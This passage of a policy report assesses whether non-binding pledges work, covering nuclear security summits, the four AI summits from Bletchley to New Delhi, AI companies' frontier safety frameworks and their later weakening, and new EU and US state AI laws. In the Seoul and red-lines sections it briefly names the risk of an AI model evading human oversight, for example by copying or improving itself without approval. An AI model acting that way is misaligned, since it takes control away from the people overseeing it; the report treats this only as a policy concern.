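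Countries kept most of their national pledges:

- About 60% of the pledges from 2010 were complete after a year, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), which helped to pay for the count.
- Countries had fulfilled more than 90% of those 60 pledges by the Seoul summit in 2012, Cann and colleagues found.
- Participants had carried out more than three-quarters of the 260 or so pledges from the first three summits by 2016, according to the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016).

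The White House was assessing its own project, and the independent researchers relied mainly on what governments reported about themselves. The totals also depend on what counts as a pledge. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 commitments over the four summits, including those in national progress reports, while the White House counted about 350.

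Selection bias is unusually easy to see in the pledges made at the nuclear security summits. Cann and colleagues say that a house gift could be an action the country "had recently completed", so governments could pledge things they had already done. Other pledges, such as hosting a workshop, were inexpensive. The summits concentrated on civilian material, although most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes. NTI notes that participants in the 2016 summit agreed on no new steps to secure military material. Russia, which has the largest stock, did not attend that year.

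### Material removed

Some of the promises were difficult to keep. Cann and colleagues report that countries recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the two main bomb materials. According to the White House, the work covered more than 50 facilities in 30 countries and involved enough material for over 150 nuclear weapons. The number of countries with such material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015.

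The world has roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material, so 1,500 kilograms is less than 0.1% of it. The benefit is larger than that share suggests, though, because thieves need only one badly guarded site. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and did so in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

The summits were responsible for only part of the 1,500 kilograms removed. The United States had been helping countries remove such material since the 1990s, and Cann and colleagues say that the summits accelerated existing plans. Leaders who were due to meet again in two years did not want to arrive with unfinished projects. The summits' effect on the risk of nuclear terrorism cannot be measured, because no terrorist had used a nuclear bomb before 2010 and none has since.

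### A binding amendment and a missing audience

The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally set security requirements only for civilian material in international transport. Governments agreed in 2005 to extend it to material in domestic use and storage, and to nuclear facilities, but the amendment needed about 100 ratifications and had only about 20 by 2009. Many leaders pledged at the summits to ratify it, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016, after more than 80 further ratifications.

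The pace rose from about five ratifications a year to about twelve. This supports the stepping-stone reading, though here the binding text already existed and the pledges were promises to accept it. But the figures in the reports by Kutchesfahani and colleagues and by Cann and colleagues imply that fewer than 30 of the new ratifications came from summit participants. More than 50 came from countries that never attended. The summits may have influenced those countries indirectly, but the IAEA was also campaigning for the amendment, and many countries may have needed several years to pass the necessary laws.

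Retired ambassador Kees Nederlof, writing in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report, compares reporting under the original convention with reporting at the summits. The convention legally obliges its members to inform the IAEA of the laws that put it into effect, but only a small portion of them did. At the summits, governments initially resisted reporting on their non-binding promises and rejected a standard template, yet more than 90% of participants submitted voluntary progress reports in 2012 and 2014. They knew that other leaders and the press would look for these reports, whereas few people noticed whether a country had written to the IAEA.

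That audience disappeared when the summits ended. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations, wrote in 2018 that momentum had slowed and that officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. American diplomats tried to continue the pledging at an IAEA meeting in December 2016, largely without success. This suggests regular meetings had contributed to compliance. But the easiest removals were already complete, relations with Russia had worsened, and Obama was about to leave office, so the end of the summits was not the only change.

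One "gift basket", a joint pledge by a group of countries at the Nuclear Security Summits, continued after the summits ended because its supporters moved it to the IAEA, where any country could join. Its members promise to incorporate the agency's voluntary security guidance into their national rules, which then bind the operators of nuclear sites. Thirty-five countries signed in 2014, and China and India joined in 2016, but few others followed.

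### Conditions that go with compliance

The evidence is strongest that signatories keep promises that demand little of them. Countries kept the North Sea promise on phosphorus more often than the one on nitrogen, and at the nuclear summits they pledged little about military material. But selection bias would also lead countries to make undemanding promises. Knowing how much a promise demands helps predict whether signatories will keep it, but is little help in predicting whether the promise will change anything.

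There is moderately good evidence that monitoring helps signatories keep their promises. Regulators corrected most of the flaws that Basel reviewers identified, and countries finished nuclear projects in time for the next summit. Who does the monitoring also matters. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question countries' self-assessments under the International Health Regulations because governments can manipulate them. Outside evaluations can help correct for this, but they are voluntary. Responsible Care's members also graded themselves at first. Outside groups now score AI companies on their promises.

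Market penalties probably make signatories more likely to keep non-binding promises, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Banks with little capital pay more to borrow, and tanker owners outside TOVALOP could lose customers. Rich countries that recruited nurses from poor ones faced no comparable loss, and the WHO code on recruitment had little effect. These cases differ in many other ways, and nobody has compared otherwise similar pledges with and without a market penalty. Market penalties also depend on what customers and investors care about. A bank's lenders care whether it might fail, but they may not care whether its failure would damage the rest of the economy.

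The evidence that small groups comply better is weak. The Basel Committee has only 28 member jurisdictions, and many were years late. The nuclear summits had almost twice as many participants and a better record, though their promises were easier to keep. The number of people who have to change their behaviour may matter more than the number of governments that sign. A promise to clean up a research reactor involves one operator, while a promise about nitrogen needs thousands of farmers to cooperate.

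## What the AI summits agreed

Governments began holding AI summits in 2023 after rapid technical progress and expert warnings rather than after a disaster, which limits any comparison with the earlier cases. Companies had released much more capable AI systems, starting with ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments had no victims to compensate and no accident report to help them work out which rule would have helped. They were responding to a predicted harm and disagreed about how likely it was.

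TIME describes the summits as originally a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The summits' subject has since changed. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counts the references to safety in each summit's main declaration. The last column of the table gives these counts.

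| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | United Kingdom | China | References to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

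### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China both signed the declaration.

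The governments made only weak commitments. They "resolve" to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and to build policies that may differ with national circumstances. They "encourage" AI developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. These commitments rate low on obligation, precision and delegation, the scales that Abbott and colleagues use. The easiest promise to check was to meet again in 2024.

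The follow-up was more concrete than the text. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It also launched what a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament called the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Several other countries then set up their own. Four companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

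### Three government texts in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces the leaders' declaration, an annex on safety research and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. China is on neither list of signatories, and India is only on the ministers' list.

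The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", already a broader agenda than Bletchley's. They supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes and, in the annex, expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for safety science.

The ministers wrote in more detail about severe risks. They named two: a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless mitigated, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. This was probably the most precise plan on severe risk that governments made at any of the four summits, because it set out what they would produce and by when. The Paris statement contains no thresholds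 and does not mention the proposals.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, each company promised to:

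1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples and take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate.
3. Explain how it would keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
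4. Set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold. It would continue only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation could achieve this, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Assign people and resources to this work and report on it publicly, although it could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

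To show how they had done this, the companies had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit, less than nine months later. This kind of document is usually called a frontier safety framework.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and testers find that a new model can do this. The company adds filters that block dangerous answers, and the testers try again. If the filters work, the company can release the model. If users can still get around them and no other safeguard works, the company has promised to abandon the model, possibly after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

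This makes the Seoul pledge deep on paper, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because keeping it could force a company to do something it would not otherwise do. But each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons, so it could move a threshold that its model is about to cross. The text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which would give outsiders a standard to apply, but it appoints no one to apply it.

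Four more companies had joined by February 2025: Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR.

### A broader agenda in Paris

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The final statement lists six priorities, the first of which is "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The other five cover trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The participants launched a platform for AI projects in the public interest, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories on AI's effects on work.

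The statement pays little attention to severe risks. The signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only specific risk they promise to keep addressing is to "information integrity". A note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) explains that the statement covers only civilian uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

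The French organisers thought AI's growing use of energy was unsustainable and wanted every kind of participant, from every country, to help reduce it. They also wanted global governance to include countries that had no part in developing the leading models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar case in a speech, warning against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

Six of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley did not sign the Paris statement: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. Britain said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. US Vice President JD Vance argued in Paris for focusing on AI's opportunities and criticised European regulation as excessive. More text on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but probably not the United States.

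Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Singh and colleagues describe the change as a broadening of scope, from earlier concerns about bias and free speech to testing models for national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government could therefore stop talking about "safety" in summit texts while its officials still tested models for some of the dangers identified at Bletchley.

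### Adoption and access in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country, and replaced "Action" in the summit's name with "Impact". Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in the Indian government, had said that its success should depend on the lives it improved rather than the number of declarations it produced (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Singh and colleagues explain that earlier summits had mostly discussed how to develop frontier models safely, which matters most to the few countries that build them, whereas India wanted to discuss who controls the computing power and data that AI needs, and how farmers, patients and students in poorer countries could benefit.

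The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries. On either count, it has by far the widest support of the four declarations. It is also the first summit text that Russia endorsed.

A few phrases from the declarations show how the emphasis changed:

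- Bletchley: AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".
- Seoul: safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals".
- Paris: there is an "urgency to narrow the inequalities" in countries' ability to use AI.
- New Delhi: "wide-scale adoption" of AI holds "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development".

The New Delhi declaration includes a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" but presents security mainly as a way to build trust and increase the benefits of AI. It does not mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration instead recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project renamed.

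The drafters were also careful not to suggest any duty. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi declaration, once in the Paris statement and not at all in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations. Governments mostly "take note of" initiatives, which they can do without supporting them. These initiatives include a charter on access to AI resources and principles for retraining workers.

The New Delhi Declaration was nearly final before the leaders arrived. A draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the version that India released on 21 February. This may help explain why Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of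 control "with greater urgency than ever" but that none of this reached the official outcome. *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi used his opening address to call for global standards of trust and for labels to identify authentic content, but the declaration contains neither.

The United States could endorse this declaration even though White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in his speech at the summit. The broad support is therefore weak evidence of agreement on how to govern AI.

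### Usage data and languages

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which 13 companies signed. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had also signed in Seoul, and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. The companies made two promises:

- To analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results as anonymous, aggregated statistics, so that governments can see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
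- To test their systems in more languages and cultural settings, especially those that existing tests neglect. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*, reports that this includes working together on new tools and benchmarks.

| | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 13 |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | How people use AI and how well it works across languages |
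| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| When to stop | If risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No such condition |
| Deadline | Safety framework by February 2025 | Usage data by the next summit |

The New Delhi promises should be easier to keep, since they never require a company to hold back a product, but they could still be useful. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise on languages a "massive step forward", because many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one standard test. Bhatia and colleagues also warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. A company could translate an English health test into an Indian language and report the score, but the test might contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. They want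 local experts to help write the tests and independent evaluators to run them, but a voluntary pledge doesn't require a company to accept either.

The New Delhi commitments do not cancel the Seoul ones, and a company can keep both. But the New Delhi declaration does not mention the Seoul commitments, so the governments missed a chance to ask companies whether they had kept them.

### The Council of Europe's convention

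States also negotiated one binding agreement on AI during this period, a convention under the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Talks began in 2022 and included the EU and eleven non-member countries, among them the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and opened it for signature in September. Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, during the Paris summit.

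The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. They must also report to each other on what they have done.

Its exemptions cover much of what worried governments at Bletchley:

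- National defence is outside its scope.
- A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, a party can choose between applying the convention's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures".

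The voluntary Seoul pledge covers more than the convention in two respects. The research exemption would leave most of a frontier model's development outside the convention, while the companies had promised to assess risks at that stage and stop if necessary. The convention's option for private companies also gives governments wide discretion over the firms that build nearly all such models.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. It was still not in force at the end of 2025, almost sixteen months after it opened for signature. In their texts, the leaders in Seoul and the signatories in Paris mentioned the Council of Europe's work in passing but did not encourage anyone to join the convention.

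### Calls for red lines

Campaigners and scientists wanted an agreement aimed directly at the most severe risks. Shortly before Bletchley, an open letter called for an AI treaty with international limits on the computing power that companies could use to train a model. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The idea also featured in Computer Weekly's coverage of the Seoul summit, which mentioned an agreement on where AI development would become "unacceptably dangerous to public safety".

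The largest appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, came during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcing them. The organisers left governments to decide exactly where the lines should be. The New Delhi declaration, adopted five months later, contains no prohibitions.

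The main difference between a Seoul threshold and a red line is that a company sets and can revise its own threshold, while a treaty would set the same red line for every company in the countries that joined. Negotiators would still have to agree on how to detect a breach. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched, but they have no equally reliable way to test whether a model could evade human control. This is a reason to start with limits on uses that are easier to define, or to require tests and reporting before attempting a general ban.

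### The UN dialogue and the Geneva summit

The UN offers a forum that includes nearly every country. In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text from September 2024, its members agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and create an independent scientific panel. The Paris signatories repeated that commitment, and the General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

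The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had already limited it to non-military AI and had asked the two co-chairs to summarize the discussion, rather than asking governments to negotiate a treaty. The summary is not binding, but the co-chairs' consultations are meant to help governments find common ground before they review the Global Digital Compact. If soft law is a stepping stone to a treaty, the dialogue is at a very early stage.

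Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the companies that signed in New Delhi are due to publish their usage data by then. Singh and colleagues, who are outside the Swiss government, suggest that the hosts also work out what "secure" and "trustworthy" should require in practice. They also propose talks on an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, that would audit AI models for countries unable to afford their own tests. They thought the leading AI countries had little interest in a global watchdog like the IAEA, but they were writing before the AI agent incidents and the White House accord later that year.

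### Whether the summits displaced a treaty

The summits do not seem to have displaced the proposal for a binding treaty on AI and human rights, the Council of Europe's convention. Negotiations on the convention began before the first summit and finished after it, and several of the governments that endorsed the summit texts also signed the convention. It has progressed slowly since then, as have many treaties that need ratification.

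No government appears to have put forward a draft treaty on severe risks from frontier models that the Bletchley or Seoul texts could have replaced. The proposals came from scientists and campaigners. An agreement would have been difficult to reach because the United States and China would both have had to join, and the US Senate might have refused its consent. The best opportunity may have been between Bletchley and the American election of November 2024, when both countries had acknowledged the danger and the US government was more open to international cooperation on AI. Neither government tried to negotiate binding limits, so it is unknown whether they would have accepted them.

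The pledges may still have discouraged governments from seeking binding rules. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". That answer fits the view that pledges relieve the pressure for binding rules, but a press office might have said the same whatever its ministers were planning. Some supporters of the pledge wanted regulation as well. Bengio welcomed it but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Tech Monitor, 2024). Two years later the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that he hoped the New Delhi commitments would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

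The governments' own texts give less support to the stepping-stone reading, in which each declaration prepared the ground for the next. On that reading, the declarations should have become more precise as scientists learned more about the risks. Instead they became vaguer, which can be a sign of unwillingness to commit. The ministers' plan for shared thresholds disappeared within nine months, and by 2026 the governments no longer mentioned catastrophic harm.

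The summits may have dropped the thresholds for reasons other than unwillingness. The number of countries roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and many of the newcomers had more urgent concerns than frontier models. Each host chose its own agenda, and the American government changed in January 2025. A smaller group with a permanent secretariat might have kept the thresholds on its agenda, as the Paris Memorandum's committee did with its inspection targets. The AI summits have no secretariat of this kind, so the next host decides whether to continue any unfinished work.

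## What became of the AI companies' promises

AI companies made their first major safety promises to a government at the White House in July 2023, and made a second pledge at the Seoul summit ten months later. Most of the leading companies have kept the easier parts of both pledges, such as publishing documents about their safety practices. Several have weakened the hardest part of the Seoul pledge, the promise to stop work on a model whose risks they cannot control. The European Union and three American states have turned some of the promises into law, but only the EU's rules include a version of the duty to stop.

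### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the original commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models, with outside help, for dangers such as assistance with weapons or cyberattacks
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
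3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how to use them appropriately
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI for major problems such as climate change and cancer

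The companies said they intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. That wording fits the view that pledges are a stepping stone to law, because it treats the pledge as a temporary substitute for law. But it did not require anyone to write the regulations, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law on AI.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether companies kept these commitments. The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that reuse their wording. The promise on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers separately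 scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched what the first group was already doing.

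Companies scored best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%. This average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models met most of these indicators automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

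A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke a promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show what the pledge changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers.

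### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required a specific document by a set date. When the Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a frontier safety framework, although xAI's was only a draft. A week later, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

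By December 2025 the total was twelve out of 20, since Magic and Nvidia had joined the pledge and published frameworks too. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows how the signatories divided:

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
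| Published neither | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, more than a year after one was due.

The three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, are all in the last row. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* observed in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the pledge. Chinese companies have instead made promises at home. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), in December 2024 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments under a state-backed industry alliance to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards.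 A July 2025 update also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Chinese developers must also register public-facing models with regulators and pass a security assessment, but these rules mostly concern content and ordinary security rather than catastrophic risks.

### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that committed it to very little. The central promise was to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and stop if the company could not keep risks below them. In METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks, nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. On that test, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the whole promise into a framework.

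*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a much stricter standard to the same twelve companies, scoring them on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Low scores are unsurprising for such a young field, but the companies could have promised much more by borrowing from one another's frameworks. A framework that combined the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 54%.

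Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" without specifying what would count, which makes it difficult to show that a company has breached its own thresholds.

There is much less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of theirs, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still implementing theirs. It relied heavily on the companies' own accounts, which it could not verify independently. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its flagship model only after a period of "broad internal use". The Seoul pledge required companies to assess risks before deploying a model, but left unclear whether use by a company's own staff counted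 as deployment.

Disputes over whether a company has kept its promises are also hard to resolve. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document about it about three weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had examined the model. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model and names nobody to decide such a dispute.

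### Promises that depend on competitors

The leading companies have also left themselves ways to lower their safeguards if their competitors do. In the table, the wording for Anthropic and Meta comes from Stelling and colleagues, and the OpenAI entry is a paraphrase.

| Company | Clause in its framework | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Weaker safeguards if a competitor reaches the same capabilities without equivalent protection |
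| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Leaving out measures that others have not adopted |
| Meta, 2025 | The threshold applies if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat | Release of a dangerous model if another model already makes the same threat possible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Weaker requirements, after OpenAI confirms that the risk has changed and announces the adjustment |

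Each clause is defensible on its own, because withholding one more model may prevent little harm if a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model. But the clauses are risky when several companies adopt them. Suppose three companies each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases a similar model without them. If one of them releases such a model, the other two can drop their safeguards without breaking their promises.

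Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Its original policy, from September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it tied each level of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It presents many of the stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It also added regular risk reports with provisions for external review. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them from 2026.

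Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company didn't feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes the policy's argument that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is serious, but it would also have applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic probably dropped it because by 2026 competition was fiercer, models were more capable and a pause would have meant giving up far more. As Downs and colleagues would predict, a deep promise with no enforcement did not last once it became harder to keep.

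Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their frameworks during 2025 with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" throughout and removed a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It replaced that example with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw the framework and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function".

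Anthropic explained its changes publicly, as the Seoul text required, but dropped the most demanding part of its commitments. The changes at Google DeepMind and xAI are harder to defend, because Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for them. The researchers caution, however, that a company might simplify its public document while strengthening its internal practice.

The Future of Life Institute reported that, by mid-2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. But the proposals depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each could verify, and no company offered to stop first. Such a pause would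 in effect need governments, whereas each company could have kept its earlier pledge alone.

### From the Seoul text into law

If companies weaken safety promises because their competitors might not keep them, a law that binds every company should help. The EU's AI Act came first. EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the Seoul pledge cannot have prompted it. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. It left the details to a code of practice, which brought the content of the companies' frameworks into EU regulation.

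Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul pledge but wanted regulation to accompany it, chaired one of the groups that drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, or they can demonstrate compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

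California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The California and New York laws work in much the same way.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main target | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer shows they pose no such risk | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
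| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

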